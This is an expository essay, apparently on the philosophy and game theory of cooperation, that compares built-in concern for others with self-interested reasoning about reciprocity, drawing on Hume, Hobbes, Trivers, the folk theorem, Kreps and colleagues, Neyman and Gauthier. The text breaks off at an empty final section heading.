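# Cooperation from built-in motivation and from explicit reasoning about reciprocity

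## The question, the basic game and three possible answers

A woman spends a Saturday helping her neighbour move into his flat, and he promises to help her paint her kitchen in a month. By then he already has what he wanted, and the painting will take up a Saturday of his own. He might go because he has worked out that she will never help him again if he stays away. He might also go because he wants to help her, and would want to even if he were leaving town the next morning.

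In biology and economics, cooperation means accepting a loss to benefit someone else. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this definition, and its human examples include food sharing, childcare and warfare. An old question is whether calculation alone could sustain such behaviour. Agents that care only about their own payoff, know everything relevant about their situation and reason well might help one another because they can work out that helping raises their own payoff. Or they might also need a direct desire to help, like the desire to care for kin.

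An agent of this kind is a self-interested reasoner, close to the egoist of moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes psychological egoism, the claim that each person's only ultimate aim is her own welfare, from rational egoism, the claim that a person ought to do whatever maximises her self-interest. The question about cooperation concerns what a consistent egoist would do, so it is worth asking even if psychological egoism is true of no one.

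Economists call the alternative to pure calculation "social preferences". The philosopher Alejandro Rosas (2013), in *Rationality and Deceit*, counts such a preference as altruistic if it is about another person's welfare and is not a means to the agent's own. Suppose someone offered the neighbour free removal men and decorators for life. If he then lost all interest in the woman's kitchen, his interest had been instrumental, but any that remained would show concern for others. Built-in motivation is a slightly wider term, since it also covers the desire to return a favour, which a person may feel only towards people who have helped him.

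### The donation game

The simplest model of a favour is the donation game, as *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* sets it out. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the other player b, where b is greater than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's own payoffs are these:

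| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Against a cooperator, defecting brings 3 instead of 2. Against a defector, it brings 0 instead of −1. The gain is 1 in both cases, the 1 point a player gives up by helping, because in a single round a player's choice doesn't affect whether the other player helps. Two self-interested reasoners therefore both defect, however clever they are, and get 0 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. This makes the donation game a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

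Having the players move in turn, as the neighbours did, does not help either. The second player is better off by 1 if they don't return the favour, so a first player who foresees this never does the favour. But the neighbours will go on living next door to each other, and if the chance of another round is at least c/b, the prospect of losing later help can keep two self-interested reasoners cooperating.

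### Why a behaviour evolved and what moves the agent

Even if returning favours benefits people, it doesn't follow that they do it because they have noticed the benefit. Biologists distinguish the evolutionary cause of a behaviour, which is the reason natural selection favoured it, from its proximate cause, which is whatever produces it in the individual at the time. Eating evolved because it keeps animals alive, but a dog eats because it is hungry. Similarly, returning favours may have spread because it brought later favours, even though the neighbour with the paint roller isn't thinking about them.

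In most animals, the two causes probably differ greatly. *What proximate mechanisms underlie helping and cooperation?*, a National Academies briefing for research teams, says that most animals lack the cognition to plan future exchanges, with possible exceptions among large-brained species. It infers that helping must have its own motivation.

People can also make the opposite mistake, inferring that a motive must be selfish because selection works through individual advantage. The philosopher Richard Joyce accused the biologist Richard Alexander of this, but Rosas thinks the charge is unfair. Alexander accepted that selection could produce real concern between close relatives, and he gave a separate argument for why it had not done so among other people. He argued that people who sincerely believe in their own good nature are better at convincing others of it, so selection favoured self-deception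 about selfish motives. If he was right, people's reports of their own kindness are poor evidence of it, because self-deceived people would give the same reports. Rosas replies that the theory is circular. Faking fairness would have helped only if people already preferred fair partners, so self-deception cannot be the origin of that preference. This reply doesn't settle how often a given person's kindness is genuine, which still has to be determined from evidence.

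The best-known account of what motivates people to cooperate, if not calculation, comes from the biologist Robert Trivers, in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). Trivers built a model in which selection can work against cheaters, who take help and do not return it. He applied it to cleaning partnerships between species, warning calls in birds and human exchange. He argued that in humans, emotions regulate the trade in favours. These include friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust and guilt, as well as dislike, suspicion and "moralistic aggression", his term for anger at cheats.

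In the neighbours' case, gratitude would incline him to turn up with a brush, and he would feel guilty if he didn't. Her anger, or just her new wariness, would leave him worse off if he stayed away. Neither of them would need to estimate the value of future Saturdays. Trivers also counted some forms of dishonesty and hypocrisy among these adaptations, and he saw each person as having both altruistic and cheating tendencies.

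O'Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, argues that selection could act on guilt, though an emotion is not itself a behaviour, because guilt can cause behaviour that benefits the individual. So on Trivers's account, cooperation evolved because it brought benefits in return, while the individual's motive for cooperating is a feeling. Trivers leaves open whether someone without the feelings, but with very good judgement, would have done just as well.

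### Two thresholds for helping

Two simple conditions show how help can occur even in a single round, where calculation of one's own payoff recommends against it.

Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964, gives the condition under which selection favours help between relatives. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, states it as br > c, or r > c/b, where b is the recipient's gain in fitness (roughly the number of offspring that survive), c is the helper's loss, and r is the relatedness of the recipient to the helper. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines r as the probability that a gene copy taken from the helper is identical by descent to one at the same place in the recipient's genome. With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed 1/3. Full siblings meet this condition because they have r = 1/2,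 and *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* notes that selection favours help between them whenever b exceeds 2c. Half-siblings have r = 1/4, which is too low.

The simple rule suits the donation game because the game's costs and benefits add together. In many real interactions they don't combine so simply, and Allen describes a theory for those cases as still being developed. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the rule's most general form applies to every case of natural selection, including those where r is zero, and is so abstract that it is debatable whether it explains anything about social behaviour. The comparison with an agent's motives needs only the narrower claim about relatives.

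Now take an agent whose preferences count its own payoff plus a times the other player's payoff, where a is some number between 0 and 1. Cooperating lowers its own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, whatever the other player does. By the agent's own lights, then, cooperating is worth ab − c more than defecting, and the agent helps when a > c/b. This is 1/3 again. For an agent with a = 1/2, the table above turns into this one:

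| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + ½ × 2 = 3 | −1 + ½ × 3 = 0.5 |
| Defect | 3 + ½ × (−1) = 2.5 | 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 in both columns. The agent still chooses by correctly calculating consequences, but it wants something that the self-interested reasoner does not.

The thresholds match because each multiplies b by a fraction before comparing it with c, but the fractions measure different things. Relatedness, r, measures shared ancestry, and microbes can satisfy Hamilton's rule without having any preferences. The weight a measures how much an individual cares about another's benefit. Selection may link the two. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's summary, kin selection theory predicts emotions such as love towards close kin. An animal whose a towards each relative equalled r would help exactly when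 Hamilton's rule favours helping. Between unrelated neighbours r is close to zero, so any concern they have for each other needs another explanation.

A fixed weight also has an obvious weakness. An agent with a = 1/2 cooperates with a habitual defector as readily as with a friend, and loses 1 each time. In Trivers's account, gratitude and anger depend on what the other person did. A plausible built-in motive for reciprocity would have to depend on the other person's behavior in a similar way.

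### Rosas's three answers

Rosas accepts, based on laboratory experiments, that some people are concerned for others, though he acknowledges that not every researcher interprets the results this way. If self-interested reasoning already recommends cooperation, what purpose does this concern serve? Rosas distinguishes three answers, which he sets out at more length in a companion article in Spanish, Rosas (2013), in *Preferencias sociales y egoísmo racional*.

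One answer is that concern is a backup. On this view, self-interested reasoning is enough both to justify cooperation and to produce it, and concern takes over when that reasoning fails. Game theorists can support the claim that reasoning is enough by citing the "folk theorem", a family of results showing that repeated games have many equilibria in which self-interested players cooperate. Rosas knows of no author who defends the backup view outright, and he suspects that those who think self-interest is enough have never asked why people also have concern. The philosopher David Gauthier comes close to the view. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argued that cooperation is rational for self-interested agents, but he also granted that most people in fact cooperate from feeling. He takes the argument to show that the feeling is not foolish.

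On the repair view, people can work out by reasoning that they should cooperate, but they cannot reliably act on that conclusion. Rosas finds this position in the work of the economist Robert Frank and of Joyce. The usual explanation is impatience. When the kitchen is due, the neighbour has to give up a Saturday now for help at some later date that may never come. Suppose the Saturday is worth 1 to him, the later help is worth 3 and nothing else is at stake. If he counts help a month or two off at less than a third of its value, he stays at home. Guilt repairs the error by making it unpleasant to stay at home today. The same reasoning would extend to other limits of a bounded agent, such as information, memory or computation that is limited or uses up resources.

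This view depends on treating the impatience as an error. Rosas points out that it makes sense for any organism to put the present first, since an animal must survive today to benefit from anything later. If the neighbour's impatience is just his preference, then staying at home is in his self-interest, and there was no mistake for guilt to correct.

Rosas defends the remaining answer, that concern is necessary. Without it, he argues, even agents who reason well would not conclude that they should cooperate, because those who can deceive or coerce others do better that way. He does not deny the folk theorem, but he doubts that agents who hold private information and have reasons to distort it can reach its equilibria. His case is an informal argument about human psychology, without a model or a simulation, and it depends on whether its assumptions about deception are realistic.

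### What evidence would favour each

All three views assume that people care about others, so evidence that they do doesn't favor any one of them. The views disagree about what would happen if people lacked this concern.

| | A flawless reasoner without concern | An ordinary person without concern |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | Cooperates | Cooperates, with occasional lapses |
| Repair | Cooperates | Often fails to, though it would pay |
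| Necessity | Defects when deceit or coercion pays | Does the same, as far as skill allows |

Mathematical models of flawless reasoners can therefore provide evidence for or against the necessity view, but distinguishing backup from repair requires evidence about real, limited agents. A model's assumptions also matter, because a proof that perfectly informed players can cooperate would not refute Rosas's position, which is about players who can hide things.

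The strongest evidence for the backup view would be people who give nothing in a one-shot game, where players never meet again and their reputations are unaffected, yet cooperate as much as generous people do when they keep meeting the same partners. Their cooperation should rise and fall with the chance of another round. The repair view predicts that such people will do worse than generous ones, and that they will fail mostly when the return is distant or the reasoning is hard. Making the return come sooner or doing the calculations for them should then close much of the gap.

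The strongest theoretical support for the necessity view would be a model in which patient and competent selfish players cannot sustain cooperation under realistic information, but can once enough of them care about others. Supporting evidence from people would be that selfish players cooperate when others can check on them and cheat when nobody can. Better reasoning should make these players better at choosing when to cheat if the necessity view is right, and more cooperative if the repair view is right.

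## Two perfectly informed players who expect to meet again

The philosopher David Hume described a similar pair of neighbours in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and both would gain if they worked together on each harvest. But neither has any kindness for the other, and each knows this. If the farmer whose corn ripens second helps today, he can rely only on the other man's gratitude tomorrow, and he expects none. He stays at home, the other does the same the next day, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

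Hume thought it hopeless to try to make people less selfish. He argued that a selfish farmer can learn to help another farmer "without bearing him any real kindness", because he expects the other to return the favour in the hope of further help. Once he has been helped, the other farmer does his part because he foresees the consequences of refusing. Promises give people another reason to cooperate, since anyone who breaks one risks never being trusted again. Hume believed that even a short experience of society would teach anyone this reasoning. In his account, a moral feeling about keeping promises develops later and reinforces self-interest, while friends continue to help each other out of affection.

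### How much future a threat needs

Suppose the farmers play the donation game at every harvest, with b = 3 and c = 1, and each always sees what the other did. After each round, they meet again with probability δ, the continuation probability. Both follow grim trigger, a strategy that includes Hume's penalty. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever.

A farmer who keeps cooperating earns b − c in every round. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. His expected total is therefore

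(b − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

If he defects, he gets b now, but his partner never helps again. His best response after that is to keep defecting, which earns him nothing. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

At δ = 0.9 the farmers can expect ten harvests together, and cooperation is worth 20 against 3 for a defection. At δ = 0.25 cooperation is worth only 2.67, so a self-interested reasoner defects in the first round and cooperation ends. Cooperation is worth more than defection when δ exceeds 1/3, the same value that relatedness or concern for the other had to exceed when there was only one round. But δ depends on the players' situation and not on their feelings, so two people who care nothing for each other can meet this condition.

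Bowles and Gintis (2007) also allow for impatience in *Cooperation*, a survey of such models. If a player values a payoff one round away at a fraction d of its immediate value, δd must exceed c/b. A player who meets a particular partner only once every k rounds discounts the return k times, so the condition becomes δdᵏ > c/b. With δ and d both at 0.9, helping is worthwhile if the two meet every nine rounds, but not if they meet every ten.

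A milder punishment can also sustain cooperation. Bowles and Gintis derive the same threshold when the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The threshold is the same however many rounds a defector waits before cooperating again. With δ = 0.9, defecting once and then cooperating through one round of punishment yields 3 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 20 = 18.3, less than the 20 from always cooperating.

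### The folk theorem and credible threats

The general version of this result is called the folk theorem because, according to *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007), game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. The theorem starts from the payoff that a player can guarantee itself even if everyone else tries to minimize it. In the donation game this payoff is 0, because a player who always defects can never lose anything. If some pattern of moves gives each player an average payoff above this minimum, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those average payoffs whenever δ is close enough to 1. The players follow a schedule of moves with those averages, and if one of them departs from it, the other holds that player down to the minimum.

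The schedule need not be fair. If one farmer helps at every harvest and the other only at every second one, the first averages 0.5 a round and the second 2.5. With permanent defection as the penalty, this is still an equilibrium once δ is above about 0.77, because the exploited farmer would gain for one round by refusing to help and then get nothing.

A threat should deter only if the player who made it would carry it out. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) explains that the basic definition of equilibrium doesn't require this. A punishment that would hurt the punisher can still keep players cooperating as long as nobody defects. The usual remedy is Reinhard Selten's subgame perfection, which requires that each player still do best by following their strategy after every possible history, including those in which someone has defected. Grim trigger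 meets this requirement when δ is at least c/b. Once each farmer expects the other to defect forever, defecting is his best reply, so he loses nothing by carrying out the threat.

Tit-for-tat fails the test when δ is above 1/3. If the partner has just defected once, retaliating leads the two to take turns exploiting each other forever, which is worth 3 − δ + 3δ² − … to the retaliator, or about 11 at δ = 0.9. Forgiving restores full cooperation, worth 20. A self-interested reasoner would therefore forgive, and a partner who knew this could defect again. Anger might make a person retaliate anyway, and so make the threat believable. Reasoners can also make threats believable without anger, because the folk theorem holds under the stricter test when everyone sees all the moves. The usual construction limits how long a punishment lasts, so that the players who have to punish don't do better by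 refusing.

### What each player must believe about the other

The theorem gives neither farmer a reason to expect cooperation. If each expects the other to defect forever, each does best by defecting, so mutual defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ. The farmers may know all the payoffs, all the past moves and each other's intelligence, and still not know which equilibrium they are in, so each also needs a belief about what the other will do.

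To see how strong this belief has to be, let p be the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, and suppose that otherwise the partner always defects. A player who tries grim trigger earns (b − c)/(1 − δ) with a cooperative partner and loses c once with a defector. A player who always defects earns b once from the cooperative partner and nothing from the other. Cooperating is worthwhile when

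p(b − c)/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)c ≥ pb,

which rearranges to

p ≥ c(1 − δ) / ((b − c)δ).

For b = 3 and c = 1, this gives the following values:

| Continuation probability δ | Lasting cooperation | Defecting on a cooperator | Least p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.67 | 3 | No p is high enough |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 3 | 1/6 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 3 | 1/18 |

At δ = 0.9 a farmer should offer help even if he thinks that seventeen out of eighteen possible partners always defect, because he risks 1 for a chance of 20. At δ = 0.5 he needs even odds that his partner will reciprocate, and at the threshold of 1/3 he has to be certain of it. Including the other strategies that real partners might use would change these numbers, but a player would still need some reason to think that his help might be returned.

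But the partner faces the same problem. Two reasoners could each stay at home because each expects the other to, without either making an error. They could avoid this if each thought the other was kind, or if they relied on a convention. Hume's farmers learn from experience that their neighbours see the same advantage in keeping promises, so each knows from the words of a promise what to expect.

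In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), the economist Ken Binmore defends a modern version of this answer. He regards a social norm as a device that evolved to select one of the many equilibria in the games of everyday life. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), he argues that norms of fairness first evolved for this purpose among prehuman ancestors. On this view, a reasoner has to know the local custom but doesn't have to care about anyone.

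### When both know which round is the last

The calculations so far assume that there is always some chance of another round. Suppose both farmers know that one of them will emigrate after the tenth harvest. Nothing can follow the tenth, so both defect then, whatever has happened before. At the ninth, helping lowers a farmer's payoff by 1 and can't change what happens at the tenth, so both defect there too. The same argument applies to every earlier harvest. Both farmers therefore end up with 0, although they would have had 20 each if they had helped each other at every harvest.

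This argument, called backward induction, rules out cooperation whether the players know the game will last ten rounds or ten thousand. If they don't know when it will end, cooperation is quite possible even when the game lasts only ten rounds on average. The game theorist Abraham Neyman notes in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that every equilibrium of the fixed-length game leads to defection in every round.

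The induction requires two clever players with common knowledge of the number of rounds. This means that each knows the number, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows this, and so on without limit. Neyman proved that a very small departure from this common knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible.

### A small chance of a different kind of partner

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) kept the length of the game common knowledge but changed what one player knows about the other. One player, Column, thinks there is a small probability q that the other, Row, can play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise Row is an ordinary self-interested reasoner.

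If Row is a reasoner, it has a strong interest in hiding this. A tit-for-tat player never defects on a partner who has just cooperated, so if Row defects then, both players know that they are ordinary reasoners in a game with a fixed end. Backward induction then leaves them with 0 for all the remaining rounds. Row therefore imitates tit-for-tat as long as doing so is worth more than a single defection.

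Row gains from the pretence only if Column cooperates too, and Column has a reason to. Take the usual payoffs, q = 0.1 and 100 rounds to go, and suppose Column has just cooperated. Column can keep cooperating until Row first defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. If Row is the tit-for-tat type, Column gets 2 in each of the 100 rounds. If Row is a reasoner, Column loses at most 1 overall. Column can therefore expect at least 0.1 × 200 − 0.9, or about 19. Row gets at most 3 by exposing itself at this point, whereas continuing the imitation is worth at least 12.6, by the bounds that Kreps and colleagues derive.

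In general, when more than (5 + 2q)/q rounds remain, Row copies tit-for-tat exactly. This threshold is 52 rounds for q = 0.1 and 502 for q = 0.01. It doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds with q = 0.1, the players defect only in roughly the last fifty, leaving aside equilibria that they could jointly improve on. The bound is loose. Kreps and colleagues mention a case in which Column is certain that Row is the tit-for-tat type. In that case their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, though a reasoner would defect only in the final one.

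Row doesn't have to deceive anyone. Suppose Column knows that Row is a reasoner, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row keeps up the imitation in the hope that it works, and Column pretends to be taken in because Column profits too. This can happen because the truth about Row is not common knowledge.

The tit-for-tat type could be someone with a fixed habit. Kreps and colleagues point out that it could also be someone whose payoffs make tit-for-tat the best choice. A person with a strong enough wish to return favours would fit this description. In a second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other "enjoys" cooperating with a cooperator. This game also has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate until the last few rounds. But that equilibrium requires each player to be unsure about the other, and the game has other equilibria without lasting cooperation.

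In these models, two calculating players who know which round is last can cooperate because one of them might have a built-in wish to return favours, even if neither does. The possible wish must depend on how the partner behaves. If Column thought only that Row might help regardless, Column could defect without losing anything. Andreoni and Miller later tested the tit-for-tat model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

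### Players who cannot count the rounds

*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) shows that players can cooperate even when neither is uncertain about the other. They have complete information and strictly maximise their own payoffs, but the complexity of their strategies is limited.

He describes the model in a later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. A player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes a move, and the current state and the partner's move together determine the next state. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. A machine that cooperates for 99 rounds with a steady cooperator and defects in the hundredth needs 100 states. Because the partner always makes the same move, the machine must enter a new state each round to keep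 count. With fewer states, it would return to an earlier one by the hundredth round and cooperate again.

If each player in a 100-round game has between 2 and 99 states, the latest round in which it can start defecting against grim trigger is the ninety-ninth. A player who defects then gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in the final round, and starting earlier loses more. Two grim-trigger players therefore cooperate to the end, and neither has a better strategy with at most 99 states. With 100 states, either could wait until the last round to defect, and the equilibrium would break down.

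Neyman's 1998 article, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, allows the players much more memory than they need for counting rounds. In long games, cooperation remains possible if one player's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. The players can agree on a pattern of moves complex enough to occupy the states they would otherwise use to count.

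Some limit on complexity is realistic. Neyman estimates that the number of strategies available in the 100-round game has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. But the limits in his game have the opposite effect from those in the repair view. They allow players with no concern for each other to cooperate to the end, where flawless reasoners would defect from the first round.

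### Large groups, mistakes and private information

Bowles and Gintis accept the results for pairs who see each other's moves but doubt that these results explain cooperation on a larger scale. In the group version of the donation game, each member can give up c to produce a benefit b, which the others share equally. Members can punish a defector only by withholding their own contributions, and this hurts everyone who has been contributing.

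Accidents add to the problem. If each player fails to help by mistake 5% of the time, a pair will see at least one apparent defection in about 10% of rounds, and a group of 20 in about 64%. Two grim-trigger players would on average have their first accident around the tenth round and never help each other again. More forgiving strategies cope better, but they still have to punish often enough to deter real defectors. Bowles and Gintis report a simulation with b twice c, δd at 0.96 and an error rate of 4%. Fewer than half the members contributed in groups of four, and fewer than 20% did in groups of six.

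Economists have also proved folk theorems for noisy information. Bowles and Gintis don't dispute the proofs, but they object that the theorems allow δ to be as close to 1 as necessary. In one leading model, if δ is fixed, the benefit players can secure falls exponentially as the group grows.

Private information causes a different problem. People who rarely meet the same partner twice could still cooperate if everyone knew who had a good record, but most help goes unseen by others. When someone refuses to help a known cheat, a bystander who hasn't heard about the cheating sees only an unprovoked refusal. Gossip could correct this impression if people told the truth, but a self-interested reasoner will spread a false report whenever it benefits. Rosas has a similar doubt about agents who can hide things. Bowles and Gintis conclude that people who care about others, and who will punish cheats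 even at their own expense, can sustain cooperation in sizeable groups with much less information.

They add that nobody has explained how self-interested players would discover such complicated strategies and all settle on the same ones. In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, Gintis (2006) made a related criticism of Binmore, arguing that folk-theorem equilibria with several players lack dynamic stability, meaning that if a few people departed from one, the group would not reliably return to it.

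Binmore again appeals to social norms. In one of his examples, the anthropologist Jean Ensminger asked members of the Orma, an East African people, to play a contribution game with no penalty for holding back. Her assistants immediately recognised it as *harambee*, the custom of collecting money in the village for projects such as schools, and the players gave generously. In real *harambee*, the villagers themselves penalise people who hold back. Binmore infers that the players were following a norm suited to a repeated game, so their gifts are not evidence of concern for others.

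Binmore accepts that such concern exists. He traces it to Hamilton's rule and to ancestors who lived mostly among relatives, and he thinks it leads most people to make only small sacrifices. He warns against designing institutions that depend on larger ones. He argues that if tax authorities stopped auditing, people would learn to cheat and there would soon be too little money for public services.

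A norm can help villagers settle on an equilibrium, which answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't by itself reveal who has held back. Ensminger also reported that national and cross-regional *harambee* collections were corrupt, and Binmore cites this as support for his view. But the corruption is equally consistent with the claim that self-interested cooperation weakens as groups get larger and people can see less of what others do.

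Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, give a more exact account of how much information a group needs to cooperate when independent noise obscures what each member does. They compared the information that monitoring can carry per member with the discount rate, which is 1 − δ if players discount the future only because the game may end. Cooperation is impossible when the information per member is much smaller than the discount rate. They also proved a near converse, a folk theorem for groups whose monitoring is good enough and meets a further technical condition. Large numbers alone therefore don't rule out cooperation among self-interested players.

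Cooperation is harder to sustain when some members of a group never cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, modelled groups that may include such members and whose players meet at random. If the players are anonymous, and given a technical assumption about how many bad members there might be, cooperation is impossible in large groups. Letting players recognise one another doesn't help much, because cooperation still fails when the group is very large compared with the square of 1/(1 − δ). A community can avoid this by splitting into smaller groups, but its members then lose some chances for useful exchange. These limits don't apply to two neighbours who can see whether the kitchen got painted.

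### Whether players could compute an equilibrium

Perfectly informed players still have to work out which strategies form an equilibrium. Borgs and colleagues proved that no fast method can find even an approximate equilibrium in every repeated game with three or more players, unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable can in fact be solved quickly.

Their proof takes an arbitrary one-shot game and adds a player called the kibitzer, after the onlooker who offers unwanted advice. The kibitzer picks one of the other players and names an alternative move. That player then pays the kibitzer whatever the alternative would have gained, or receives the difference if it would have been worse. The kibitzer's best advice earns nothing only when no player could have gained by moving differently, meaning that the players are at an equilibrium of the original game. In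 any equilibrium of the repeated version, the players must keep the kibitzer from earning anything. A method for finding equilibria of repeated games would therefore also find equilibria of one-shot games, which is already known to be hard.

The result has little bearing on Hume's farmers. With two players, the harshest punishment is easy to compute, and Borgs and colleagues note that an equilibrium can then be found quickly. Even in larger groups, players of the donation game don't need to search for a punishment, because the harshest one is to stop helping. The difficulty arises for a method that has to work in every game.

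Halpern and colleagues accept the proof but dispute what Borgs and colleagues conclude from it. They argue that if computation matters because real players are limited, a player who considers deviating should be limited too. Borgs and colleagues had allowed any deviation, including ones that no practical computer could work out, and their players could not remember calculations from earlier rounds. Halpern and colleagues gave the players memory, restricted them to feasible computation and assumed, as most cryptographers do, that secure public-key encryption exists. Under these assumptions, an algorithm can efficiently find an approximate equilibrium.

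In this equilibrium the players follow a fixed schedule. If one departs from it, the others use their moves in the game to send one another an encrypted random number. They use it to generate a shared sequence of random-looking moves, which lets them coordinate a punishment that the defector can't predict. A defector with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and prepare for each move. In a second version, Halpern and colleagues made the threats credible by shortening the punishments and changing the encryption keys often. People in a village don't punish cheats this way, so the construction doesn't describe their reasoning, but it shows that limits on computation need not prevent cooperation among self-interested players.

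## A single encounter between agents who can predict each other

Hume's farmers keep their promises because later harvests depend on it. Suppose the neighbour who promised to help the woman paint her kitchen has since taken a job abroad. He leaves for good the morning after the painting is due, and nobody he meets there will ever hear whether he helped. No one can then punish him by withholding later help, which is the threat the folk theorem relies on. Painting lowers his payoff by 1 and gains him nothing, since she has already carried his boxes. A self-interested reasoner in his place could gain from being reliable only if the woman had been able to tell, before she helped him, whether he would paint.

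### The Foole and the sensible knave

Thomas Hobbes discussed this situation in *Leviathan* (1651). His "Foole" holds that a man can reasonably break a promise when he benefits from it, even after the other party has performed. Hobbes first answered that the Foole may get away with it, but he could not have counted on that, and a reckless gamble doesn't become reasonable because it succeeds. His second answer was that nobody can survive without allies where no government keeps the peace. If a man thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies, they will accept him only by mistake, and he can't sensibly rely on their mistakes.

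Rosas objects that this works only if the Foole cannot deceive anyone. The "sensible knave" in Hume's *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) treats honesty as a good general rule but breaks it whenever he can do so unseen. He might even deal fairly for years to prepare one large fraud. Hume did not claim to have an argument that would convert such a man. He wrote that a man whose heart does not rebel at these maxims has "lost a considerable motive to virtue". Hume added that knaves tend to give in to temptation and get caught, but that is due to weak self-control and wouldn't apply to a flawless reasoner.

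### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without appealing to feelings, by comparing two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits it most at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people it expects to cooperate and defects on everyone else. According to Darwall (2022), Gauthier argues that straightforward maximising is self-defeating, because people who always maximise often do worse by their own standard when others won't make agreements with them. If the woman could see that her neighbour would never pick up a brush, she would leave him to move his own furniture, and he would end up with 0 instead of 2.

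Gauthier called real people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not infallibly. Whether constraint benefits them then depends on how often people judge correctly.

Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in a population that meets at random for one-shot donation games. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability p and earn b − c each. Otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a plain maximiser, it mistakes the other for one of its own kind with probability q. It then loses c, and the plain maximiser gains b. All other meetings yield 0. The average payoffs are

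constrained: rp(b − c) − (1 − r)qc

plain: rqb

and constraint pays better when

p/q > [b + c(1 − r)/r] / (b − c).

With b = 3, c = 1 and equal numbers of each type, constrained agents get an average payoff of p − q/2 and plain agents get 3q/2. Constrained agents therefore do better only if p is greater than 2q.

Gauthier's own formula in *Morals by Agreement* uses a different scale, on which being exploited is worth 0 and exploiting someone is worth 1. Mutual defection is worth u′ and mutual cooperation u″, and he requires

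p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

On this scale, the donation game has u′ = 1/4 and u″ = 3/4. With r = 1/2, the two terms are 3/2 and 1/2, which again sum to 2.

The condition can also be stated as a required accuracy. Suppose a constrained maximiser judges each partner separately and is equally likely to be right about either type. Because costs and benefits add in the donation game, the probability of being right can replace p, and the probability of being wrong can replace q.

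| Constrained share of the population | p must exceed | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6q | 86% |
| 25% | 3q | 75% |
| 50% | 2q | 67% |
| 90% | 1.56q | 61% |

Judging others slightly better than chance is therefore not enough for constrained agents, even when nearly everyone is constrained. When constrained agents are rare, they have to be excellent judges, because most of their mistakes will be trusting people who exploit them.

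### Faking the signs

These calculations treat accuracy as fixed. Rosas argues that selfish people would drive it down, and his argument runs through three imaginary populations.

In the first, everyone is selfish and everyone's intentions are fully visible. Others defect against anyone who intends to defect, so each person does best by intending to cooperate and then doing so. Nobody is exploited, even though people don't care about one another. In the second, people are still selfish, but their intentions are translucent, or only partly visible. Each person now has a reason to fake the signs of cooperativeness while planning to defect. As people get better at this, their judgements of one another become less accurate and eventually fall below chance. Cooperating with those who look cooperative is then no longer worthwhile, so cooperation disappears, and so does deceit, because there is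 nobody left to exploit. In the third, a substantial proportion of people have a real disposition to be fair and refuse to fake. Their honest signals make appearances informative again, so cooperation survives among them, though some selfish deceivers exploit it.

The break-even calculation above implies that cooperation would collapse sooner than Rosas supposes. When the two types are equally common, cooperation stops being advantageous once people's accuracy in judging each other falls to 67%, well before it falls to chance. But his second population collapses only if people learn to fake faster than they learn to detect fakes, and he gives no measurements of either rate. He also assumes that every egoist keeps scheming, whereas a constrained maximiser who has really changed his disposition signals it as honestly as a fair person does. Gauthier and Rosas therefore disagree about whether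 a self-interested reasoner would change his disposition or only pretend to.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) agreed that people do better to be trustworthy than to be left out of agreements, but thought they would do better still to appear trustworthy and break promises whenever that benefits them. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to manage this. They would sometimes fail to hide their intentions while negotiating, and on balance they would do better to be trustworthy. His claim is about the average person. By his own formula, a gifted liar among poor judges of character would do better to remain a plain maximiser.

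### Whether to act on a disposition that pays
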